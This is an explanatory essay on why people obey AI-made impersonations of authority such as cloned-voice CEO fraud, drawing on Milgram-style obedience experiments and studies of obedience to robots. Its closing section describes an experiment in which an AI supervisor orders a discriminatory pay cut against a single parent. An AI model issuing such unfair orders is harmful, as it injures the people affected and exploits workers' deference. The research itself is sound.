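# Why people obey AI-made impersonations of authority, and what this implies for the risk of AI persuasion

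## What is a synthetic authority figure, and how does obeying one differ from being deceived or persuaded?

A synthetic authority figure is an AI-made imitation of the voice, face or writing of someone with the power to give orders or certify facts, such as a chief executive, a company lawyer or a police officer. Criminals use these imitations to get people to transfer money, and the person who does so is often an employee who routinely makes payments on instruction. One explanation for why this works is that the fakes have become too good to recognise. A competing explanation is that people carry out apparent orders without checking them, even when the fake is poor. Both are often confused with a third idea, that AI systems are becoming better than people at changing minds.

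Suppose an accounts clerk at a building supplier gets a phone call late on a Friday afternoon. The caller sounds like the finance director, who is travelling, and even trails off the way she does, but the director did not make the call. The caller says the company is about to buy a competitor and its lawyers need a deposit of £180,000 before the banks close. She adds that nobody else in the office can know yet and that a solicitor will email the account details. The clerk notices that the line sounds oddly flat and that the director has never phoned him about a payment before. But he sends sums of that size to suppliers most months, and he pays.

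The caller used voice cloning, which means generating speech that imitates a particular person from recordings of them. A cloned voice is a kind of deepfake, which is AI-generated audio, image or video that imitates a real person. Fraud by telephone or voice message is called vishing. The scheme behind the call is older than voice-cloning software. Investigators call it business email compromise (BEC), in which a criminal poses as an executive, supplier or adviser to redirect a company's payment. When the criminal poses as a senior executive giving an order, it is also called CEO fraud.

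Almost everything that happens to the clerk that afternoon follows a script that predates cloned voices. *Business E-mail Compromise*, an alert from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) based on complaints up to May 2016, describes payment requests sent from an executive's hacked or spoofed account while the executive is traveling, for amounts close to what the firm normally pays. It also describes callers who claim to be lawyers on a confidential matter and press for speed or secrecy, sometimes at the end of the working week. Despite the name, the definition of business email compromise (BEC) in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) also covers phone numbers and virtual meeting applications, and complainants reported just over $3 billion in BEC losses for 2025.

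### Obedience, deception and persuasion

The clerk paid because the caller told him to and he believed the caller was the finance director. Perhaps he also paid because a deposit on an acquisition seemed sensible to him.

Obedience is doing what an authority orders because the authority orders it. *The Domain of Authority* (Knowles, 2007) adopts the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's account of what makes a command authoritative. Such a command is peremptory, meaning that it cuts off deliberation, so the reasons the subordinate had been weighing no longer count. It is also content-independent, meaning that the order is the reason to act, whatever it happens to require. A soldier told to advance and a soldier told to stay put have the same reason for what they do, which is that they were ordered to do it. This helps a fraudster because a clerk who treats the call as an order has stopped asking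 whether the acquisition makes sense.

Knowles also argues that all earthly authority has a domain, and that a command loses its peremptory force once it is an open question whether it falls inside that domain. He borrows John Locke's example of a sergeant who can order a soldier up to the mouth of a cannon but cannot order him to hand over a penny of his own money. Companies can use this limit for prevention. A finance director can normally order a payment, but suppose the company's rules require a clerk to confirm the request by calling the supposed requester on a number that did not come with it. If nobody, including the director, may waive this callback, an order to skip it is outside her domain, so the clerk can make the call without disobeying anyone.

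Psychologists use "compliance" more broadly than "obedience". *Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004) defines compliance as acquiescence to a request. Textbooks disagree about where obedience begins. W. W. Norton's *What Is Social Influence?* counts running an errand for your boss as compliance and reserves "obedience" for responses to demands, while a Macmillan textbook limits "compliance" to requests from people who generally have no authority over you. Because fraudulent orders are often phrased politely, it is simplest to use "compliance" for acting on any request and "obedience" for cases where the requester is an authority.

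Cialdini and Goldstein also distinguish authority based on rank from authority based on expertise. The finance director in the story has rank. The solicitor certifies that the deal is real but cannot give the clerk orders, so a clerk who relies on him is trusting an expert.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. It also points out that "deceive" is a success verb, so deception occurs only if someone ends up with the false belief. A person can deceive without stating anything false, for example by putting on a police uniform, issuing a command, or faking an accent while telling the truth. The command "Pay this account today" is neither true nor false, but the clerk is wrong about who is speaking. The voice is an authority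 cue, a sign of rank or legitimacy like a title or a letterhead, and here the cue is false. If the clerk suspects the caller throughout and pays anyway, the fraud has succeeded even though the clerk, strictly speaking, has not been deceived about the caller.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or chooses through what one says to them. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, adopts a definition that requires the audience to keep "some measure of freedom", and describes rational persuasion as giving someone reasons that change their mind. A caller who persuades the clerk leaves him thinking that the deposit is a good idea, which a caller who commands him doesn't need to do. Cialdini and Goldstein note that Stanley Milgram's participants remained opposed to the experimenter's orders even as they followed them and delivered what they took to be electric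 shocks. Superhuman persuasion, the ability to change minds or behaviour more effectively than the best human persuaders, would therefore be different from the ability to pass as someone's boss.

Some researchers define persuasion more broadly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats persuasion as any influence aimed at changing belief or behaviour. It defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, and deception as a kind of manipulation. By these definitions, the whole cloned call is persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) concedes that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. The broad definition is reasonable for testing chatbots, but for payment fraud it obscures the difference between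 a clerk who has come to believe in the deal and one who has no view of the deal and does what the director wants.

Obedience and deception also overlap in a more basic way that better definitions can't remove. Few people obey a boss they know to be fake. An impostor has no authority of his own, so a clerk will obey him only if the clerk thinks the director might be on the line. Nearly every case of obedience to a synthetic authority figure therefore involves some deception, or at least some uncertainty. How much deception and obedience each contribute, and which is easier to counter, remain in dispute.

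On the compliance reading, impersonation fraud succeeds mainly because people act on apparent orders without checking, even when they have doubts. Rash (2019), in *FBI Crime Report Lists Business Email Compromise as Top Scam*, described business email compromise, in which the fake is an email, as a scam aimed at organisations that depend on "unquestioning obedience" to supervisors. On the deception reading, the fraud succeeds mainly because the fake is too good to recognise. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), a study of how people judge synthetic speech, leans towards the deception reading. It warns that tailored attacks can deceive even trained professionals, especially when the impersonation relies on voice alone, and it calls for awareness and education alongside technical safeguards. Official advice in IC3's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide*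 addresses both explanations, recommending that organisations teach staff to identify fraudulent emails, phone the requester and have two people sign off on payments.

### Splitting up the probability that the clerk pays

A standard identity from probability makes the disagreement more exact. Let "believe" mean that the clerk takes the caller to be the finance director, and let "doubt" cover everything short of that, from faint unease to near certainty that the call is fake. Then:

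P(act) = P(believe) · P(act | believe) + P(doubt) · P(act | doubt)

The vertical bar means "given that", and P(doubt) is 1 − P(believe). A better fake raises P(believe). Authority, secrecy and urgency raise both conditional terms, the chance of paying given belief and given doubt. A clerk who is sure of the caller may still want to ask a colleague whether the payment is in order, but secrecy rules that out and urgency leaves no time for it. People also sometimes comply despite doubt. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in scam calls, cites earlier work by Tu and colleagues in which people often went along with such calls while expressing suspicion.

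Suppose that 70 of every 100 clerks who get the call believe it, and that 80% of those who believe it pay, compared with 30% of those who doubt it.

P(act) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.09 = 0.65

If better software lets the criminal convince 90 clerks in 100, P(act) rises to 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. Belief rose by 20 points but payment by only 10, partly because some of the newly convinced clerks would have paid anyway. Each extra point of belief raises payment by P(act | believe) − P(act | doubt), which here is half a point. Much of the dispute is about the size of that difference. Once clerks are listening to the call, realism hardly matters if doubters pay nearly as often as believers, but if doubters never pay, the fraud's success rate is proportional to belief.

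The money is lost only if nobody stops the payment after the clerk has decided to make it, so the last step is to multiply:

P(loss) = P(act) × P(nobody stops the payment)

This second factor includes a compulsory callback, a second approver and the bank, because these checks apply whether or not the clerk believes the request. Suppose the chance that nobody stops the payment is 0.4. With the original clerks, P(loss) is 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26. The company might train its staff to recognize fake voices and so halve belief, from 0.7 to 0.35. P(act) would then fall to 0.475 and P(loss) to 0.19. Or it might tighten its checks and halve the chance that nobody stops the payment, from 0.4 to 0.2, which would reduce P(loss) to 0.13. Tighter checks reduce P(loss) more in this example only because clerks who doubt the request still pay 30% of the time. If those clerks never paid, either measure would reduce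 P(loss) to 0.112. The real figures, and the cost of each measure, have to come from evidence.

The formula is only an accounting device, and its terms are not independent. A clerk under pressure may not listen closely enough to notice the flat line, so authority can raise belief as well. A very good clone may leave a doubting clerk only slightly uneasy, and so more likely to pay than a deeply suspicious one. *Many phish in the 𝒞* finds a similar problem in signal detection models of phishing, which describe people partly by how well they tell fraudulent messages from genuine ones. That single measure mixes together the effects of different persuasion tactics. An experiment that counts only payments therefore cannot show which term changed. It has to measure belief and behaviour separately, much as Akbulut and colleagues did.

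The formula also does not distinguish obedience from persuasion, because a good argument for paying the deposit raises the same conditional terms as a curt order does. Distinguishing them requires other evidence.

### Five tests

The three accounts make different predictions on five points. The table presents each account in a fairly pure form. "Openly artificial authority" means a supervisor that people know to be a machine, as opposed to a machine passing for a person.

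| Test | Compliance reading | Deception reading | Persuasion account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does realism matter? | Little, once the fake is good enough to carry the authority cue | A great deal; success climbs with quality | Only where it makes the argument more credible |
| Do people act while doubting? | Often | Rarely; doubt usually ends the fraud | Only if the case for paying outweighs the doubt |
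| Do people obey an openly artificial authority? | Yes, if it seems to hold a legitimate position | No; without a mistake about identity the effect should vanish | As far as its reasons are good |
| Does argument quality matter? | Little; a bare order is enough | Little, beyond a plausible story | A great deal |
| Which cuts losses more, training people to spot fakes or compulsory checking? | Checking | Training, while people can still learn to hear or see the difference | Checking, if the caller cannot talk the clerk out of it |

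The test involving machine authorities is less direct than some of the others, because an employer who puts a machine in charge of a task gives it real authority, and people who follow its instructions are not being deceived. Their obedience would show that people can follow orders without being mistaken about who is giving them, but not that a clerk who has spotted an impostor would still pay him.

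The effect of argument quality also needs careful interpretation. McKenna sets out the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people weigh a message's merits when they are motivated and likely to put in effort, and otherwise rely on simple cues such as the speaker's standing. A clerk with fifty minutes until the banks close is unlikely to weigh the message carefully. If replacing a strong argument with a weak one leaves payment rates unchanged, that is evidence against persuasion by reasons. But a psychologist who counts deference to a speaker's status as persuasion could still say the clerk was persuaded, and would then disagree with the compliance reading mostly about what the word "persuasion" covers.

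The last test also has a limitation. People who think fakes are already too good for any listener to detect should expect training to fail, and should support compulsory checks as firmly as people who blame obedience. Better results from checking would therefore favour the compliance reading only where trained people can still tell the fake voice from the real one.

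## What do the obedience experiments show about why people follow orders?

The compliance reading depends on the claim that many people will carry out an instruction from someone in charge even when they have good reason to stop. Most of the evidence goes back to Stanley Milgram, a Yale psychologist who ran 23 versions of one experiment in 1961 and 1962. Psychologists still argue about why his participants acted as they did. The experiments also differ from payment fraud in that the man giving the orders really was running the session, so participants had no reason to wonder who he was.

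### Milgram's procedure

Each participant thought he was taking part in a study of memory and punishment. Robbins describes the staging in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*. An experimenter in a grey technician's coat introduced the participant to a mild-mannered man of 47, who posed as another volunteer but worked for Milgram. The two drew slips to decide who would teach and who would learn, but both slips read "teacher". The experimenter then strapped the accomplice, now the learner, into a chair in the next room, fixed an electrode to his wrist and sat the participant down at a shock generator. It had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, with labels running from "Slight Shock" to "XXX". The participant felt one real shock of 45 volts, but the learner never received any.

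For each item in the memory test, the participant had to go through five steps:

1. Read out a word and four possible matches.
2. Tell the learner whether his answer was right.
3. After a wrong answer, announce the voltage of the shock.
4. Press the switch.
5. Read out the correct pair.

After each wrong answer, the participant moved up one switch. The learner made his mistakes from a script, and in most versions he grunted, then shouted to be let out, then screamed, and after about 330 volts went silent. If the participant balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order: "Please continue", then that the experiment required it, then that going on was absolutely essential, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the participant still refused, the session ended. Milgram counted him as obedient only if he went to 450 volts.

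Forty psychiatrists whom Milgram consulted beforehand expected about one participant in a thousand to go to the end. In the first version, in which the learner pounded on the wall but never cried out, 26 of 40 did, the 65% that textbooks quote. When the learner shouted protests through the wall, 25 of 40 went to the end.

### How obedience changed with the situation

Milgram then varied the set-up. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked his counts against the handwritten data sheets at Yale and pooled the 21 conditions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Across these conditions, 43.6% of the 740 participants obeyed. The rate in individual conditions ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40.

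| Condition | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner shouts protests from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Experimenter leaves and is available by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 4 of 20 (20%) |
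| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Another teacher presses the switch; the participant only reads the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Participant chooses the voltage himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Shabby office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |

In the telephone condition, the experimenter explained the task in person and then left. Milgram reported that some participants assured him over the phone that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the weakest switch. They could disobey without openly defying him because he could not see what they were doing.

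Other people's refusals had an even larger effect. Two of Milgram's accomplices sat beside the participant as fellow teachers and quit one after the other, and only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end alone. Disagreement between authorities reduced obedience nearly as much. When one experimenter wanted to stop and the other wanted to continue, 4 of 20 participants reached 450 volts in the part of the session that allowed it.

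Haslam and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of the experiment changes the odds of obedience when the others stay the same. The coefficient for an absent experimenter is −1.14, which multiplies the odds by e^−1.14, or about 0.32. When the learner protested from the next room, 62.5% of participants obeyed, which is odds of 1.67 to 1. Removing the experimenter would lower those odds to 0.53 to 1, or about 35% obedience. The coefficient for fellow teachers refusing is −2.49, which would lower obedience from 62.5% to about 12%.

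Prestige mattered less than textbooks suggest. The drop in obedience in Bridgeport was small enough to be chance, and when the experimenter put an apparent fellow volunteer in charge, 11 of 20 participants still followed his orders up to 450 volts. In the model, having a peer in charge was associated with slightly more obedience, though Haslam and colleagues suspect this is a statistical artefact. Participants did need someone to tell them to raise the voltage. When they could choose it themselves, only one in forty reached the maximum.

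One weakness of these comparisons is that Milgram ran his conditions at different times and did not assign people to them at random. Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb, two Polish psychologists, used random assignment in a 2024 study of 160 people. For ethical reasons they stopped at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* reports that 69 of 80 participants (86%) obeyed every instruction when the experimenter was in the room, and 59 of 80 (74%) when he was next door. Distance still reduced obedience, but much less than in Milgram's experiments. The drop may be smaller because the sessions ended at 150 volts, before many of the refusals that distance makes easier would have occurred.

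### Replications

The 150-volt limit comes from *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009), which repeated the study without its most stressful part. At 150 volts, the learner first demands to be let out. In the condition Burger copied, 79% of Milgram's participants who passed that point went on to the end, so Burger stopped there and estimated how many of his own participants would have done the same. He also screened out vulnerable people and told everyone repeatedly that they could leave and keep the money.

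Uzelac and Yang report in *Obedience to Authority* that 70% of Burger's participants continued past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's, a difference that could be due to chance. If 79% of the Burger participants who continued had gone on to the end, about 55% of all his participants would have reached 450 volts (0.70 × 0.79). Surprisingly, people who first watched another teacher refuse obeyed as often as those who had not. Burger used one refuser where Milgram had used two, so one may not be enough to reduce obedience.

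Doliński and colleagues (2017) repeated the short version in Poland with 80 participants aged 18 to 69. Smith (2017) reported in *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* that 90% pressed the tenth and last switch. The team wanted to know whether people would hesitate more over shocking a woman, but too few refused for them to tell. The right comparison for the 90% is with the 82.5% who got past 150 volts in Milgram's laboratory, where about half of those who defied him did so only after that stage. The Polish result therefore doesn't mean that people have become more obedient since 1961.

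### Why did they go on?

Milgram explained obedience by the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes and stops feeling responsible for what he does. McCauley (2025), in *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, says that most psychologists never took this seriously. Milgram had no independent evidence that responsibility shifted, and the theory cannot explain why other people in the same situation refused. His participants also did not seem much like passive instruments. They sweated, trembled and stuttered, and Uzelac and Yang note that many tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answer.

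Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, still defend the theory. They concede that when participants later divided responsibility for the learner's suffering, the fully obedient ones assigned only slightly more of it to the experimenter than to themselves. But they point out that people may blame themselves afterwards for something that did not feel like their own doing at the time.

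Emilie Caspar, who studies obedience with brain recordings, has tried to measure that feeling as it happens. Her participants take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks, and she tells them in advance exactly what will happen. People report less responsibility for shocks she orders than for shocks they choose to give. Under orders, they also judge the delay between pressing the button and the shock to be longer, which she interprets as a weaker sense of having caused it. McCauley objects that she never measured how much responsibility people passed to the experimenter, so that shift remains untested. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), Caspar reports that only 27 of about 800 people disobeyed her.

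The main rival to the agentic state is Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam's theory of engaged followership (this is not the Haslam who pooled Milgram's data). They argue that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and with science, and thought they were helping with something worthwhile. Their best evidence is how participants responded to the experimenter's prods. *Responses to Milgram's prods* gives the figures from Burger's replication, which Burger, Girgis and Manning analysed in 2011. Of the participants who heard each prod, 64% continued after the first, "Please continue", 46% after the second and 10% after the third. Nobody continued after the fourth, which told them they had no choice and was the only prod that was unmistakably an order. According to The Psychologist, Burger's team concluded that the experiments show less about obedience than about how readily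 people act out of character in some settings.

The falling percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because the prods always came in the same order. Anyone who heard the fourth had already resisted three times, so the figures would fall even if all four prods were equally strong. Grzyb and Dolinski add that the fourth prod contradicted a promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. Alexander Haslam and Reicher tested prods separately in an online study with an unpleasant task, and found that appeals to science worked better than orders. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that nobody in that study faced a moral dilemma or harmed anyone.

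Other evidence counts against engaged followership. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as often when they believed the study was a commercial marketing test. Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, measured how strongly participants identified with the experimenter and found no effect on how often they refused to give real shocks. This leaves fairly little support for the idea that devotion to the cause was the main motive, although it may have been one of several.

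Almost nobody went to 450 volts without direction, so instructions mattered despite the dispute over the fourth prod. That prod was a blunt command, and it failed with people who were already refusing. A polite request from a person in charge can also work as an instruction. The clerk in the finance director's call would have heard "could you get this out today?" as one.

David Kaposi, a psychologist who listened to recordings of 140 of the sessions, writes in The Open University's *'Please continue'* that this phrase was by far the most common prod and almost always worked. When the experimenter tried arguments, participants tended to leave. The experimenter was presumably arguing mostly with people who were already close to quitting, so this is not a fair comparison of argument and instruction. But it is hard to find much in these sessions that resembles persuasion by good reasons.

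Fear of an awkward scene may explain a good deal of the obedience. Milgram noticed that participants dreaded seeming rude if they refused the experimenter face to face. Grzyb and Dolinski describe an analysis that sorted his conditions by whether stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter. Completion rates averaged 54.61% in the conditions that required a clash and 11.25% in those that didn't. Fear of a scene explains the telephone result better than the agentic state does, although the conditions in each group also differed in other ways.

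### Did participants believe the shocks were real?

If participants saw through the set-up, they were only playing along. Gina Perry went through Milgram's papers and concluded that about half of the participants fully believed the shocks were real, and that 66% of that group disobeyed.

Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz used better-timed evidence, the interviews that the experimenter recorded straight after the sessions. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not* (Jarrett, 2017) summarises their findings from 91 of these interviews. Of the 46 participants who had gone to the end, 72% said at least once that the learner had not really come to harm. Just under 60% said they had been following instructions. Fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment, which fits poorly with engaged followership.

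These participants had just done something terrible, or thought they had, and had good reason to play down the harm when explaining themselves to the man who had told them to do it. "Not really harmed" also covers two different beliefs. One participant figured that somebody had let the learner out. Another said, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me". He was trusting the person in charge to have checked, which is different from seeing through a fake. An employee might naturally think the same way about a payment that a director has asked for.

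Nearly all participants in Caspar's studies obey, even though they know the shocks are real. But the shocks are mild and the other person has agreed to them, so her participants have less reason to refuse than Milgram's did. Even so, doubt about the shocks is unlikely to explain Milgram's obedience rates on its own, though it probably raised them.

### The steps that obedient participants skipped

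In 2026 Kaposi and David Sumeghy published a study of whether people carried out the rest of the five-step procedure, which Milgram had not scored. They coded 136 recorded sessions from four conditions close to the baseline. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that none of the fully obedient participants followed the whole procedure. They always pressed the switch, but 48.4% of their shock sequences contained a violation, such as not announcing the voltage or not reading out the correct answer. For participants who eventually quit, the figure was 30.6% before they stopped giving shocks.

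The most common violation of the procedure in the obedient sessions was reading the next question while the learner was shouting. He could not have heard it, so another shock was bound to follow. Robbins reports that obedient participants did this in 28.7% of the sequences in which he protested, and the others in 9.4%. Seven of the people who quit had followed every step correctly until they refused. The experimenter had told everyone to follow the procedure exactly, but he rarely corrected anybody.

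Kaposi and Sumeghy argue that the orderly scientific study broke down into unauthorised violence. They say the experimenter's silence worked as a form of coercive control, because the rules no longer applied but the pressure to give shocks remained.

The recordings fit that account, but they also fit more ordinary explanations. The two researchers accept that audio cannot show why somebody skipped a step, and stress or forgetfulness would sound the same. Part of the gap between the groups may come from timing, because violations were rare early on and rose with the learner's protests, and people who quit missed the later stages. The obedient group talked over the learner more at every point where he protested, which partly addresses this problem. The claim about coercion is weaker. Milgram had written prods for people who would not give shocks but none for people who forgot to read out an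 answer, so the experimenter's silence may have been a gap in the script. Nobody has run an experiment that varies whether the experimenter responds to such violations.

People can also break the rules while obeying. The participants kept doing the one step that the experimenter insisted on and dropped the ones he didn't seem to mind about. This is evidence against engaged followership, because a person committed to the science of memory would want the learner to hear the question. It is consistent with the idea that people do what the authority in front of them appears to want. A hurried clerk could make the same mistake by making a payment and skipping the checks that were supposed to come before it.

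### Orders from strangers in ordinary settings

People in a laboratory expect to take instructions. In a study published in 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling tested obedience in a setting closer to ordinary work. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned nurses on hospital wards and asked each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug named Astroten. He said he would sign the paperwork when he arrived. The nurses didn't know him, and hospital rules allowed them to take orders only from doctors they knew. The drug was not on the approved list, and its label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the pills, which were actually harmless, before an observer stepped in.

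Hofling had also described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 of them said they would refuse. People are evidently bad at predicting whether they would obey a doctor over the phone.

Rank and Jacobson repeated the study in 1977 and got a different result. They telephoned 18 nurses, used the name of a real doctor and asked for an overdose of a drug the nurses knew. The nurses could also talk to each other. Only 2 were prepared to give it.

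Leonard Bickman looked at whether clothes alone could carry authority. In experiments he published in 1974, he sent men out on the streets of Brooklyn dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard. They told passers-by to pick up a paper bag, give a stranger a dime for a parking meter or move away from a bus stop. People obeyed the guard most often, and they did so even when he walked off after giving the order. Guards have no power to make anyone pay for a stranger's parking, so the order fell well outside what Knowles would call their domain. The uniform seems to have kept people from asking. (Researchers vary email signatures and job titles in phishing tests for much the same reason.)

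The closest precedent for an AI-made authority figure is a series of hoax calls to American fast-food restaurants that ended in 2004. The caller said he was a police officer, accused a young employee of theft and told the manager to hold and strip-search her. At a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, an assistant manager kept an 18-year-old in a back office for hours, and a man she brought in to help followed the caller's orders to the point of sexually assaulting the employee. Then a maintenance worker refused to take part. The hoax ended when the assistant manager phoned her own boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and learned that she had been asleep. A jury later acquitted the man charged with making the call.

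Nobody knows how many managers hung up on the caller, so we can't use these calls to estimate how often people obey. They do show that an impersonation may need very little. The caller used no technology beyond a telephone, and he imitated a role rather than a particular person, so he had no familiar voice to get wrong. The deception collapsed as soon as somebody checked one of his claims with a person he did not control.

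### Why the telephone was weak at Yale and strong in the hospital

When the experimenter gave orders by phone, obedience fell to 9 of 40 participants. Yet in Hofling's study, 21 of 22 nurses obeyed a caller they had never met. The telephone alone can't explain this difference, and the three telephone studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Milgram's telephone condition | Hofling's nurses | Rank and Jacobson's nurses |
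|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order | Experimenter the participant had just met | Doctor they did not know | Caller using a real doctor's name |
| Task | New and strange | Everyday | Everyday |
| Sign of harm | Shouts and screams | Dose limit on a label | Dose limit on a drug they knew to be toxic |
| Could consult colleagues | No | Little opportunity | Yes |
| Obeyed | 9 of 40 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

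Routine partly explains why the nurses obeyed. They gave medicine on a doctor's word all day, and 10 of the 22 had accepted a similar order before, so they could go along with the call by simply continuing to work. Milgram's participants had never shocked anyone before, and at every switch they had to decide again whether to do something plainly unpleasant.

Harm was also much harder to ignore at Yale. When the experimenter left and gave orders by phone, participants could still hear the learner screaming in the next room, and he was the only other person there. The nurses had only a dose limit on a label to warn them. Rank and Jacobson's nurses also had a dose limit, but they knew what the drug did, so they could understand what exceeding the limit meant.

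Those nurses could also ask a colleague, which may have mattered as much as knowing the drug. Rank and Jacobson changed both conditions at once, along with the doctor's name, and ran their study eleven years later, so it can't show which change made the difference. The teachers who refused to continue in Milgram's experiment are better evidence that other people matter, though they did more than offer an opinion, since they got up and stopped.

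I would add one more difference, though none of these studies tested it: whether the person giving the order would find out. -->

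## Do people obey machines they know to be machines?

All the orders described so far came from people, though some of them lied about who they were. Psychologists have since had robots and AI programs give the orders. Participants in these studies know they are dealing with a machine, so they should not obey if people obey only because they are deceived about who is giving the orders.

In laboratory studies, a robot has the authority to give orders because the researchers tell participants that it is running the session. People who obey it may really be obeying the institution, so interpreting each study requires knowing who put the machine in charge.

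### Renaming files for a robot

The most recent direct comparison is *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025). Participants did a deliberately dull job, changing the extensions of computer files, while supervised by either a human experimenter or Pepper, a humanoid robot. If they seemed reluctant, for instance by pausing for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to continue. Among participants supervised by the robot, 63% obeyed, compared with 75% of those supervised by the human.

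People also worked more slowly for the robot. SWPS University, where the team is based, gives averages of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human, and 224 files completed compared with 355. If everyone had slowed down that much, output would have fallen by about 70%, but it fell by 37%, so a few very slow people probably account for much of the slowdown. These people may have been secretly doing less than they were asked, like some of the people Milgram's experimenter supervised by telephone.

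In *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), James Young and Derek Cormier describe the original version of their obedience experiment at the University of Manitoba. They asked people to rename image files for 80 minutes and told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. When somebody tried to stop, the experimenter went through four prods modelled on Milgram's, starting with "Please continue. We need more data" and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue". For half the participants, the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and for the other half it was Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. Of those with the actor, 86% stayed to the end, compared with 46% of those with the robot.

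Participants argued with the robot, offered it compromises and tried to reason with it. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken but had kept renaming files.

An operator in the next room controlled this robot's speech and gestures, according to the researchers quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. The researchers told participants that the robot had advanced artificial intelligence and needed "thinking time", which gave the operator a chance to react. They were passing off a person as a machine, the reverse of a fraudster's deception. Participants also believed they were helping the engineering department test its robot, and the researchers suspected that some of them saw a person as the real authority.

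Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young (2015), in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, compared a robot that seemed autonomous with a remote-controlled one. They found no effect on obedience, but they had only 32 participants across several conditions and could easily have missed one. The robot's body made no detectable difference either. Obedience was 46% for Nao, 38% for a disc-shaped robot and 50% for a machine that looked like a computer server with lights. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the machine has. The server had no face and made no gestures, so people probably didn't obey it because it reminded them of a human boss.

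### Shocks ordered by a robot

Renaming files burdens only the person who does it. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested whether people would hurt someone else on a robot's orders. It used the shortened version of Milgram's procedure, which stops at 150 volts, with 20 people taking instructions from a robot and 20 from a professor. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 90% of each group pressed all ten switches. The two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

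Forty people are too few to show that robots and professors have equal authority. With 18 out of 20 obeying in each group, a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction would still fit the data. Nearly everyone obeys the human in the shortened procedure, which leaves little room for a human to get more obedience than a robot. Grzyb and Dolinski later found the same 90% obedience with a human experimenter in a group of 40. The session also ends too early to show whether people would stop obeying a robot sooner than a professor at higher voltages.

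The robot only followed a script that the researchers had written, and the participants had agreed to take part in a university study. The university's prestige may not have mattered much. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) ran the shock procedure both at a university and elsewhere and found that the location had no significant effect on obedience, although somebody was clearly in charge of the session in both settings.

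Agrawal and Williams (2018) came closer to testing whether people obey a machine with no institution behind it. They stationed a robot guard at a building's exit and had it give people instructions without first establishing its authority to do so. About 60% complied, but people could reasonably assume that whoever ran the building had put the robot there.

### When an AI supervisor orders something unfair

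Organisational researchers got a different result when they tested unethical orders in an office setting, using four online experiments with 1,701 participants in total. In the first, each participant played a human resources officer who had to recommend a pay cut for Jamie Williams, a single parent with a two-year-old. After they named a figure, their supervisor told them to cut the salary by $4,151, saying that single parents take more days off. The supervisor was either a senior specialist called Alex Davie or an AI program called CompNet. In the story, the company had placed the supervisor above them and let it decide on their promotion, so CompNet also had the company's authority.

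The researchers measured how far people moved from their first figure towards the one they were ordered to use:

adherence = (final cut − first cut) / (ordered cut − first cut)

A score of 0 means ignoring the order and 1 means following it completely. The average was 0.24 when the AI gave the order and 0.31 when the human did. At those rates, someone who first proposed a cut of $1,000 would raise it to about $1,756 under the AI and $1,977 under the human. In the fourth experiment, where participants thought they were setting a real person's bonus, the scores were 0.29 for the AI and 0.40 for the human.

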